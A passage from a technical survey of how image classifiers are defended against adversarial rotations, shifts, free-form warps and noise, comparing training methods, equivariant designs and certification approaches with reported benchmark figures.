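The flow penalty preserves accuracy under attack better than the input gradient penalty. Averaged over both networks and three penalty weights, it kept 13.2 percentage points more accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step attack and 41.9 points more under the stAdv objective. On CIFAR-100, the differences were 6.2 and 16.6 points.

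Deformation training does better than the penalty under the single-step and 20-step attacks, but at $\lambda = 700$ the penalty does better under the other two. Xia and Li attribute this to overfitting. Deformation training uses pictures from the multi-step attack, so the network becomes especially good at resisting that kind of search, while the penalty doesn't depend on any particular attack. Combining the two generally gave the best results, which fits this explanation.

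The size of the deformations could also explain the difference. Deformation training covers only fields within the budget of 0.01, while the stAdv objective and evolution strategies have no fixed budget. If they produce larger fields, the network may fail because pixels move farther than in training, rather than because the search works differently. Running all four searches with the same budget would separate the two explanations. The difference is also smaller on CIFAR-100, where VGG-11 kept 36.7% under the 20-step attack after deformation training and 36.9% with the penalty at $\lambda = 700$.

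### Were the attacks strong enough?

With the penalty at $\lambda = 700$, the classifier kept 66.9% accuracy against the stAdv objective but only 63.7% against a single small step. With both defences at $\lambda = 400$, the accuracies were 76.3% and 71.6%. A good search with no fixed limit on displacement should find at least as many errors as one small step, so the stAdv search must be missing many errors.

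The flow penalty may cause the attack to miss harmful deformation fields. In Xia and Li's general form, the attack minimises the loss for a wrong target label plus a constant, which they set to 10, times the size of the perturbation. If the flow gradient is small, moving the pixels slightly increases the size term more than it reduces the loss, so the attack leaves the picture almost unchanged. The flow penalty trains the network to have a small flow gradient where the attack starts. High accuracy under this attack is therefore little evidence that no harmful field exists farther away.

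The effect of raising the penalty's weight from 400 to 1,000 supports the same conclusion. Accuracy rises by 12 percentage points under the stAdv objective, but by only 4 under evolution strategies and less than 2 under the 20-step attack.

Earlier defences are another reason for caution. Finlay and Oberman (2021) note that several defences motivated by the idea that "gradients should be small" later turned out to suffer from *gradient obfuscation*, meaning that they hid the gradient from the attacker without removing the errors. Xia and Li didn't design an attack against their own penalty, such as one that starts from many random fields or uses deformations computed on another network. They also tested only two fairly small networks on small pictures.

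On ResNet-18, the flow penalty has no advantage over intensity adversarial training under the 20-step attack, the stronger of the two attacks with a fixed budget. Accuracy under this attack was 59.6% with the penalty and 61.3% with intensity training, and the two defences had almost the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best evidence for a real advantage comes from an attack using evolution strategies, which reduced accuracy to 57.9% with the penalty and 35.7% with intensity training. This attack doesn't use the network's gradients, but a loss that is flat near the original picture could weaken it too.

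### Training on the worst of ten

A defender can't rely on gradients to find the worst combination of rotation and shift, and trying all 775 combinations on the grid for every training picture would take far too long. Engstrom's group instead apply ten random combinations to a picture each time they use it, run the network on the ten resulting copies, and train on the copy with the highest loss. This requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long.

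They compared this with plain random augmentation, which trains on one random rotation and shift per picture. They also tried both methods with a wider range than the attacker's, rotating by up to 40 degrees and shifting by up to about 13% of the picture's width. The table gives accuracy under the full grid search, with and without the voting method described below.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | CIFAR-10, grid with voting | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, grid with voting |
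|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% | 7.9% | 76.0% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random | 90.0% | 58.9% | 69.7% | 66.0% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Random, wider range | 88.8% | 61.7% | 76.5% | 66.2% | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 69.2% | 77.3% | 76.1% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| Worst of 10, wider range | 91.0% | 71.2% | 81.5% | 74.6% | 50.2% | 56.2% |

On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 10 percentage points and raised it under the grid search by less than 2. Training on the worst of ten raised accuracy under the grid search by 21 points without lowering it on unaltered photographs. On MNIST, random augmentation was nearly as effective as training on the worst of ten, raising accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% to 95.8%, compared with 97.3%.

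Random augmentation seldom produces images that the network still misclassifies. Suppose 2% of the allowed rotations and shifts of a picture fool the network. One random draw fools it 2% of the time, but at least one of ten draws does so 18% of the time, and the network then trains on an image it misclassifies.

Because the mistakes are rare, an augmented network also looks safer than it is. The CIFAR-10 network trained with random augmentation kept 85.9% accuracy under the gradient search and 79.9% under ten random tries, but only 58.9% under the grid search.

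### Voting over several copies

Engstrom's group also tested a defence that needs no retraining. The program makes several copies of each incoming picture, randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the picture's width. It then classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the attacker has already turned the picture by 30 degrees, a copy can end up turned by as much as 45.

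Voting can help because the harmful angles are scattered. If the attacker finds an isolated angle at which the network fails, most copies will be at nearby angles where it succeeds. Voting therefore requires a network that is usually right on rotated pictures. The standard CIFAR-10 network isn't, so voting lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.6% to 80.4% and left it at 7.9% under the grid search. On MNIST, voting lowered the standard network's accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% to 18.8%.

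After worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10, voting raised accuracy both on unaltered pictures and under the grid search. For the wider range, the first rose from 91.0% to 93.4% and the second from 71.2% to 81.5%. On ImageNet, voting also raised accuracy under the grid search, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by a little over one percentage point. On MNIST, it changed the accuracy of these networks by less than one point, sometimes for the worse. Training still accounts for most of the improvement from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. Voting also requires more computation, because each prediction takes as many passes through the network as there are copies.

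These results cover only the three numbers that describe a rotation and shift. Engstrom's group didn't test the trained networks against free-form displacement fields.

### Penalising changed predictions

Worst-of-10 training asks the network to label the altered picture correctly. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, also ask it to give the altered picture the same probabilities as the original. If $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities for the labels, one version of their loss is

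$$L(x', y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x'), f(x)\big), \qquad D(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The function $D$, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two lists are equal. Suppose there are two labels, and the correct one gets a probability of 0.9 for the upright picture and 0.6 for a rotated copy. The classifier labels both pictures correctly, but $D$ is about 0.31, so training still pushes the two lists closer together.

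The next table gives their results for a ResNet-32, averaged over five training runs. The attack is again a grid of 775 rotations and shifts.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random, with penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
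| Worst of 10, with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| Gradient search, with penalty | 90.0% | 78.9% | 96.1% | 92.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed about a fifth of the errors that remained after worst-of-10 training, and it helped random augmentation even more. With the penalty, training on one random copy per picture gave better results than training on the worst of ten without it, with a fraction of the computation. Drawing 20 copies instead of 10 raised accuracy by less than a point and took about three times as long. On CIFAR-100, a similar penalty on the squared difference between the outputs raised accuracy under the grid search from 38.2% to 49.3%.

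Training with five gradient steps per picture, combined with the penalty, gave the best result on CIFAR-10, as the last row of the table shows. This is surprising because gradient search is a weak attack on these networks. One CIFAR-10 network trained with gradient search and no penalty kept 89.9% accuracy when attacked with gradient search, but only 69.7% under the grid search. Training examples apparently don't have to be the most damaging ones to be useful, though it is unclear why these work so well.

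Yang and colleagues checked whether their grid was too coarse by testing 7,500 combinations instead of 775. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, and that of one trained without it fell from 70.4% to 68.3%. The coarse grid therefore slightly overstates the accuracy of both networks, though less for the penalised one. The group chose the penalty's weight $\lambda$ by accuracy on the test pictures, which biases the comparison in favour of the penalty. The bias is probably small, since the penalty helped over a wide range of weights.

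They also prove that resistance to rotations and shifts need not reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose every picture belongs to exactly one set of rotated and shifted versions, and the correct label doesn't depend on the version. If a classifier gives different outputs within a set, replacing them all with the best of those outputs doesn't raise its average loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss therefore also has the lowest ordinary loss. The argument fails for noise because the ranges of allowed noise around different pictures can overlap, so a noisy picture can belong to more than one.

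The assumption of separate sets is an idealisation for rotations too, because a picture turned by 30 degrees has its own range of 30 degrees, which overlaps with the original's. The experimental results match the theorem on SVHN, where house numbers naturally appear at different tilts. Worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised accuracy on unaltered SVHN pictures from 95.5% to 96.1%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 90.4%.

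### Networks that turn with the picture

Instead of teaching a network about rotations, a designer can build them in. A network $f$ is *equivariant* to a set of movements if moving the picture changes the network's internal responses in a predictable way:

$$f(g \cdot x) = \rho(g)\, f(x)$$

Here $g$ is a movement, such as a quarter turn, and $\rho(g)$ is the matching rearrangement of the responses. One common design applies every filter in four orientations, so a quarter turn of the image only rearranges the responses.

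Dumont and colleagues compared such networks with ordinary ones of about the same size. They used rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis, and stAdv. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 77.9% | 52.1% |
| Shifts | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Rotations and shifts | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| stAdv | 83.4% | 83.1% |

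The design helped considerably against rotations and shifts, but hardly at all against free-form deformations. On MNIST, it lowered stAdv's success rate from 92.6% to 80.1%. Another design, equivariant to rotations by any angle, lowered the rate to 77.7% but was more vulnerable to rotations and shifts than the ordinary network. On ImageNet, the gain against combined rotations and shifts was about one percentage point.

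The rates for rotations and shifts appear to be averages over all the movements, not worst cases. Shifts alone succeeded slightly more often than shifts combined with rotations. That couldn't happen if the attacker always chose the best option, because the combinations include shifts with no rotation. An average failure rate of 88% is strangely high for an ordinary network. Engstrom's standard network misclassified only 39% of pictures after a random movement, even though the rotations went up to 30 degrees. Dumont's ordinary network may have been unusually fragile, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other networks.

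Yang's group used the grid search to measure worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10. After standard training, their equivariant network kept 16.9% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for the ordinary ResNet-32. This small benefit is understandable, because equivariance to quarter turns doesn't determine how the network treats a turn of 10 degrees. Adding random rotations to the training raised the equivariant network's accuracy to 71.6%, compared with 58.3% for the ordinary network. But the ordinary network reached 73.5% with both random augmentation and the penalty on changed predictions, so that level of resistance didn't require a special design.

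Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, built networks equivariant to rotation and scale and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Their fully equivariant 10-layer network kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD without adversarial training, but the perturbation bound was 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Both attacks change pixel intensities, so the result doesn't show whether the network resists deformations. Dumont's group had found no significant benefit from equivariance against two intensity attacks.

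Wang and colleagues also added attacks of size 0.01 to pictures that already had a fixed elastic distortion. Accuracy was 6.8% for the ordinary network, 11.5% with a rotation-equivariant branch, and 1.9% with both a rotation and a scale branch. The distortion wasn't tailored to the network, so this still isn't a test against adversarial deformations.

### Straightening the picture first

A network can also include a component meant to undo the movement before classification, which was the original purpose of Jaderberg's spatial transformer. Yang's group found that a network with this component kept 36.7% accuracy on house numbers under the grid search, about twice that of an ordinary network. When both networks were trained with random rotations, the one with the spatial transformer did slightly worse, at 79.3% compared with 82.6%.

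They trained a separate network to estimate the rotation and shift, and report up to 84.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the grid search, their best figure for this approach. However, they got it by subtracting the estimate from the attacker's true movement and applying only the difference to the original picture. A real defender has neither the original nor the true movement. When they used the estimate to straighten the attacked picture itself, accuracy was 42.8% to 44.9%. Moving a picture twice can push more of it out of the frame and leave more empty space, which probably explains much of the loss.

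Spatial transformers are also hard to train. Without constraints, they can converge on useless solutions, such as collapsing the picture into a line, according to *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025). To prevent this, the paper's vision transformer estimates quantities such as rotation and scale separately and keeps each within set limits. This kind of straightening can't undo a free-form warp, which needs a separate displacement for every pixel.

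### Learning the deformations during training

All the searches so far rely on a formula for how pixels move. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training for natural changes that have no such formula. The defender first uses examples to learn a model of how the pictures vary, then trains the classifier against the variations the model can produce. The protection depends on how well the model covers the changes that occur in use.

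*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* also uses a displacement field, but an attacking network produces it and is trained together with SAM2, a model that outlines objects. The two are linked by a *gradient reversal layer*, which leaves values unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. A single backward pass therefore adjusts SAM2 to lower the loss and the attacking network to raise it, without a multi-step search on each picture. The attacking network also subtracts the average displacement from its field, so it can bend the picture but not shift it as a whole.

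Training with learned deformations helped only slightly. The model was tested on 23 collections of pictures that differed from its training data, and scored out of 100 for how well its outlines matched the correct ones. The average was 79.9 without added perturbations, 80.4 with learned deformations, and 80.8 with random noise instead. Combining the deformations with learned changes in colour and contrast gave 81.6. These tests measure performance on unfamiliar kinds of picture and don't include an attacker who searches for a harmful deformation after training.

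## Can one classifier resist both kinds of perturbation?

A single network can resist both kinds of perturbation fairly well if the attacker has to choose one kind for each picture. It does much worse if the attacker can rotate a picture and then add noise to it. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Rowe and colleagues, the network that did best against this combined attack kept 35% accuracy, compared with 49% when the attacker had to choose one kind.

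### Three attackers

Suppose the limits are noise of 8/255, rotations of 30 degrees and shifts of 3 pixels. An attacker can use them in three ways:

- The *union attacker* picks whichever kind does more harm to each picture, but never uses both on the same one.
- The *affine attacker* splits the budget between them, for example by rotating up to 15 degrees, shifting up to 1.5 pixels and adding noise of up to 4/255.
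- The *composition attacker* uses both in full on the same picture.

Let $R_\beta(x)$ be the picture after a rotation and shift within a fraction $\beta$ of the limits. The affine attacker can produce any picture of the form

$$R_\beta(x) + d, \qquad \|d\|_\infty \le (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

The union attacker must set $\beta$ to 0 or 1. The composition attacker may use the full movement, $R_1(x)$, and the full noise bound $\varepsilon$ together. Each attacker in the list can do everything the previous one can, so a classifier's true accuracy cannot rise from one to the next.

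Tramèr and Boneh introduced the affine attacker. Rowe's group object that its limits are unreasonable, because people can't tell a rotated picture from the same rotated picture with faint noise. An attacker who rotates a picture therefore has no reason to use less noise.

*Union accuracy* is the share of pictures that a classifier gets right whichever kind of perturbation the attacker picks. It can't exceed the lower of the two separate accuracies, and it is lower than both if different pictures fail under each kind. A classifier with 80% accuracy under noise and 80% under movement could have a union accuracy from 60% to 80%.

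### Training on both kinds

Tramèr and Boneh make two altered copies of each training picture. They compute one with PGD noise, $x_\infty$, and choose the other as the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, $x_{RT}$. Their "max" strategy trains on the copy with the higher loss, and their "avg" strategy trains on both:

$$\text{max: } \; \max\big(L(x_\infty, y),\, L(x_{RT}, y)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{avg: } \; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(x_\infty, y) + L(x_{RT}, y)\big)$$

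The first strategy targets the union attacker directly, while the second lowers the average error over the two kinds of perturbation. Both require running every attack on every picture, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

The noise bound was 0.3 on MNIST and, on CIFAR-10, 4/255, which is half the usual value. The next table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images from each dataset. The "ceiling" is the lower of two classifiers' accuracies, where each classifier was trained against only one kind of perturbation.

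| Pictures | Ceiling | "Avg", union attacker | "Max", union attacker | "Max", affine attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.4% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

Training on both kinds is far better than training on one. Against the union attacker, the noise specialists had only 0.2% accuracy on MNIST and 8.7% on CIFAR-10, and the movement specialists had 0% on both. The "max" networks still fall short of the ceiling by about 8 percentage points on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. Some of that gap may not come from a conflict between the two kinds of robustness, because the ceiling assumes that the two specialists' failures overlap as much as possible.

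The "max" network's failures under the two attacks overlap heavily. On MNIST, its accuracy was 89.6% under noise and 85.6% under movement. Its union accuracy was 83.8%, only 1.8 points below the lower figure. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some pictures are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

On CIFAR-10, both networks reached 100% accuracy in training, so the shortfall appears only on new images. The networks may be memorising the training set because they can't learn features that withstand both kinds of attack.

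A footnote in the paper suggests that training is part of the problem. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black areas at its edges, so a program could send pictures with black edges to the movement specialist and all others to the noise specialist. That would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, about 77%, but the "avg" network reached only 73.0%. The rule would be useless against a composition attacker, because a rotated picture with noise would go to the movement specialist, which has 0% accuracy under noise.

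Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, also found that networks trained with the two strategies can resist one kind of attack very well and another badly, and that the balance changes unpredictably between datasets. Their alternative tries a step of each kind at every stage of the attack and keeps the most harmful one. On CIFAR-10 it raised union accuracy from 40.6% to 47.0%, but that result covers only three kinds of noise, each with a different norm. The method would need adapting for warps, because a displacement field and a list of brightness changes aren't steps in the same space.

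### Why splitting the budget helps the attacker

Mixing two kinds of noise helps an attacker little. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, half the noise budget has half the effect, so a mixture's effect is a weighted average of the two full effects and can't exceed the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for linear classifiers, and their CIFAR-10 network behaved similarly. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ noise with $\ell_1$ noise, whose total change over all pixels is limited, lowered the network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

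The effect of a movement doesn't shrink in proportion to its size. In their artificial task, the spatial attacker swaps the strong feature with the most harmful value within reach. The most harmful of 24 random values is usually almost as harmful as the most harmful of 49, so an attacker who uses half the allowed movement still does most of the damage and can also add half the allowed noise. They prove that, in this task, mixing noise and movement is strictly stronger than using either alone against any linear classifier that gives positive weight to every feature and the most weight to the strong one.

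Consistent with this, accuracy in the experiments fell by another 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could combine both kinds of perturbation. These figures may understate the drop, because the attack tried random movements and added noise to each instead of searching for the best combination.

### Small warps with noise on top

Zhang and Wang train against a composition attacker who uses free-form warps:

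$$x'(u) = x\big(u + t(u)\big) + d(u), \qquad \|t(u)\|_2 \le 0.3 \text{ pixels}, \qquad \|d\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

Their attack updates the field and the noise in alternating passes:

1. It warps the original picture with the current field, adds the current noise and computes the flow gradient. It then updates the field with the generalised gradient sign method.
2. It warps the original again with the new field, adds the same noise and computes the input gradient. It then updates the noise with a PGD step.

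The second pass accounts for the new edge positions. The table compares *joint training* on these pictures with training on noise or warps alone. All figures are for CIFAR-10, and each attack took 20 steps.

| Training | Unaltered | Noise | Warp | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, noise | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Multi-step, warps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Multi-step, joint | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
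| One-step, noise | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| One-step, warps | 94.1% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
| One-step, joint | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

Multi-step joint training more than doubled accuracy against the combined attack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 9 points compared with noise training. It also improved resistance to noise more than noise training did. This doesn't establish that training on warps helps against noise, because joint training also ran for 300 passes through the data instead of 100, aimed each attack at a random wrong label, and smoothed the correct labels.

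Over the full training run, it also required about four times as many gradient calculations as noise training. Each update took five attack steps with two gradient calculations apiece, plus one for the weights.

The one-step results look much better, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, but are less trustworthy. The one-step joint network is the one that lost 11 points under noise when the attack took more steps. A related network, trained by updating the field and the noise from the same gradient calculation, was right on 91.8% of unaltered pictures and 95.5% of pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method. Since the attack raised accuracy, it was clearly not finding the network's weaknesses.

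With that caution, alternating passes seem to help. Accuracy against the combined attack was 53.1% with alternating passes, 31.8% with the warp and the noise treated as two isolated attacks, and 23.8% with one-step training and a single pass.

The order in which the noise and the warp are applied has a fairly small effect. A network trained on pictures with noise added before the warp kept 62.1% accuracy against attacks in the same order and 59.8% against the reverse. Both figures are higher than those of the network trained with the warp first.

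The benefit was smaller on house numbers, where one-step joint training kept 38.8% accuracy against the combined attack, compared with 35.0% for one-step noise training. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 26.6% and 14.5%.

### Large movements with noise on top

Rowe and colleagues tested the composition attacker with rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to 3 pixels and noise of about 8/255. All their defences use TRADES, with the penalty applied to the largest change in the network's output over $A(x)$, the set of pictures the attacker can reach. The defences differ in $A(x)$:

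- Noise training and movement training each use one kind of change.
- Union training computes both and penalises the more harmful one.
- Composition training finds the worst of ten movements and then adds PGD noise to that copy.
- Alternating training randomly chooses noise, movement or their composition for each picture.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results with a penalty weight of 6. The noise comes from Adaptive AutoAttack, a stronger attack than plain PGD, and training times are for a single graphics processor.

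| Training | Unaltered | Noise | Movement | Union | Composition | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% | 35 |
| Movement | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21 |
| Union | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% | 50 |
| Composition | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% | 47 |
| Alternating | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% | 30 |

Union training scored only 2 to 5 points below each specialist and was almost as accurate on unaltered pictures as noise training. But it doesn't prepare a network for both changes at once, and accuracy fell from 49.9% to 14.3% when the attacker could combine them.

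Alternating training did much better against the composition attacker and took less time than noise training, because it computes fewer attacks per picture. It even beat composition training, which targets that same attacker. Rowe's group conclude that alternating schemes can help a network balance its resistance to different attacks.

The advantage over composition training is less consistent than it appears in the table. On MNIST, the alternating network kept 61.7% accuracy against the composition attacker, compared with 58.2% for the composition-trained network, but the ranking reversed at penalty weights of 1 and 3. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 3 to 6 lowered the composition-trained network's accuracy from 25.8% to 19.4%, so that network may simply have trained badly. The group used the same random seed throughout and didn't report repeated runs.

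All the composition figures are probably too high, because the attack tries 300 movements but adds noise only to the image produced by the one that does the most harm by itself. Another movement might do less harm alone but leave the image more vulnerable to noise.

The group also prove that no linear classifier can be right more than half the time against a composition attacker in a version of Tramèr and Boneh's task with $d \ge 24$ features. They assume weak features that average at least $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, noise of twice that average, and a strong feature that the attacker can move to $d/8$ positions. Without an attack, a linear classifier can exceed 99% accuracy on the same task. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, which may do better.

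Real attackers could combine more than two changes. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) combine rotation with changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and their attack also searches for the most harmful order in which to apply them. They report that, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training on such combinations clearly outperforms training on noise.

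### Training on a perceptual distance

All these defences need a list of the changes to expect. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead train against any change that leaves a picture looking similar. They measure similarity with LPIPS, which compares how a network responds to the two pictures:

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

The list $\phi(x)$ contains the rescaled outputs of the network's internal layers. *Perceptual adversarial training* solves the usual min-max problem with the bound $d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$. The network used to measure distance can be the classifier itself or a separate one, here AlexNet, an older convolutional network.

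LPIPS suits this purpose because, unlike an $\ell_p$ norm, it gives similar values to different kinds of change that people find equally noticeable. Laidlaw's group checked LPIPS against about 14,000 human judgements of whether two pictures shown in turn were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference.

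The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a ResNet-50. The union attacker here chooses among $\ell_\infty$ noise, $\ell_2$ noise, stAdv and recolouring. "Random" training uses one randomly chosen attack at each step.

| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ noise | stAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% | 0.0% |
| All four, random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
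| All four, "avg" | 86.8% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| All four, "max" | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

Perceptual training with the classifier's own distance matched "max" training, although it used none of the four attacks and took a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version resisted stAdv better than a network trained on stAdv. It also had the highest union accuracy, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 23 points below the 94.8% that ordinary training reached.

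On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual training gave 32.5% accuracy when a model had to withstand all five attacks on each image, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training. Laidlaw's group didn't run "max" or "avg" training there because of the computation required, so the large margin is over weaker competitors. On unaltered images, perceptual training gave 72.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training.

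The method also does not protect a classifier from every change that people would not notice. A strong attack that searches within the LPIPS bound reduced the two perceptual networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.1% and 9.8%.

### Adding new attacks later

Much of the recent work on multiple attacks still leaves out warps. *S2O* (2026), for example, reports union accuracy only for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise. Two studies from 2025 include warps.

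Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider a defender who learns of attacks one at a time and updates an existing network. They started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on $\ell_2$ noise, which kept 2.1% accuracy under the warping attack stAdv. Ten passes of further training on stAdv raised this to 54.5%. Training next on $\ell_\infty$ noise reduced accuracy under stAdv to 11.2%, and training on recolouring reduced it to 3.9%.

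To prevent this, they keep sampling the old attacks, choosing those with higher losses more often, and add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores $h$:

$$\lambda \max_{x' \in A(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2$$

With both measures, the final network had 58.5% accuracy under the stAdv attack. The table compares the whole training sequence with training on all four attacks from the start.

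| Training | Unaltered | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| "Avg" | 87.8% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| Random | 86.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| One after another, with penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

The sequence came within 3 points of "max" training in less than half the time. But on CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, training on all the attacks from the start worked better.

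Random training worked fairly well here, but it gave Laidlaw's network only 0.7% accuracy against the same four kinds of attack. The networks differ, and Dai's group halved the $\ell_2$ bound, but neither difference obviously explains why Laidlaw's network failed almost completely under stAdv. That failure may be due more to a poor training run than to a general flaw in random sampling.

The stAdv figures call for some caution. Dai's group tested robustness to noise with a strong standard set of attacks but ran stAdv for only 20 steps, and a penalty that flattens the scores can make a gradient search less effective. The size of the warps is also unclear. The group gives 0.05 as the original stAdv bound, but in Xiao's paper that number is the weight of the roughness penalty. If the group used it as a limit on displacement in coordinates from −1 to 1, it allows shifts of up to 0.8 pixels on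 CIFAR-10.

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) start from noise-trained networks and continue training on 21 attacks, including Elastic warps. At each step, their program picks one attack, favouring those that have recently lowered the losses and giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried. On CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy under attack from 33.5% to 51.8%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.9% to 85.3%.

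Most of the time saved comes from running one attack at a time. The method averaged about 40 minutes across three datasets, compared with 13 hours for computing all 21 attacks at every step. Choosing attacks at random with fixed probabilities also took about 40 minutes and gave 51.4%, a difference within the variation between runs.

These averages give each of the three noise attacks six times the weight of any other attack, so Elastic hardly affects them. They are also higher than union accuracy, which assumes that the attacker chooses the most harmful of the 21 attacks for each picture, as a real attacker would.

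## Can resistance to deformations be proved?

Researchers can prove that a classifier resists some deformations. Most of the proofs cover either free-form warps of up to about half a pixel or movements with only a few parameters, such as rotations.

A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the prediction for a particular picture. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a better search might succeed. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and for which a method finds such a proof. The true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under an attack. For example, *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures against every rotation of up to 30 degrees, and the same classifier was about 69% accurate under the paper's attacks. A missing certificate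 doesn't show that a harmful rotation exists, because the proof method may be too crude.

### Why a larger noise bound doesn't work

Certificates against noise cover few visible warps, and enlarging the noise bound doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each source point may move by up to 0.3 of a pixel along each axis, and a black pixel has white neighbours to the right, below and diagonally between them. If its source point moves the full distance towards them, the black pixel keeps a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so its value rises from 0 to 0.51. The noise bound would have to be at least 0.51. Noise of that size can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no method could certify two pictures of different digits. A useful proof has to cover the changes a warp can make and as few others as possible.

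### Bounding every pixel

One way to prove resistance to deformations is to work out the lowest and highest value each pixel can take. For example, in a row with the values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, if pixels can move at most half a pixel left or right, the second pixel can range from 0 to 0.25 and the third from 0.25 to 0.75.

Within a square of four pixels, the interpolated value is linear along each axis when the other coordinate is fixed. Ruoss and colleagues use this to show that the value's extremes lie on the boundary of the area that the source point can reach. If the limit on displacement applies to each axis separately, checking a few corner points is enough. This takes at most 0.02 seconds per picture, even on ImageNet. The intervals between the extremes are exact for greyscale pictures, since each picture inside them results from some displacement field. For colour pictures they are slightly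 too wide, because the three channels have to move together.

The next step is to pass the intervals through the network. A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the low end of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the high end. Repeating this kind of calculation for each layer gives a range for each label's score. If the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no allowed warp can change the prediction.

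Plain intervals are fast to compute but don't capture how values depend on each other. In a toy network from Ruoss's group, intervals bound the wrong label's score between −1 and 0 and the correct label's between −0.375 and 0.875. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the correct label always scores higher. Bounding each value above and below by linear functions of earlier values proves that the correct label's score is always higher by at least 0.125.

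### How a smoothness limit helps

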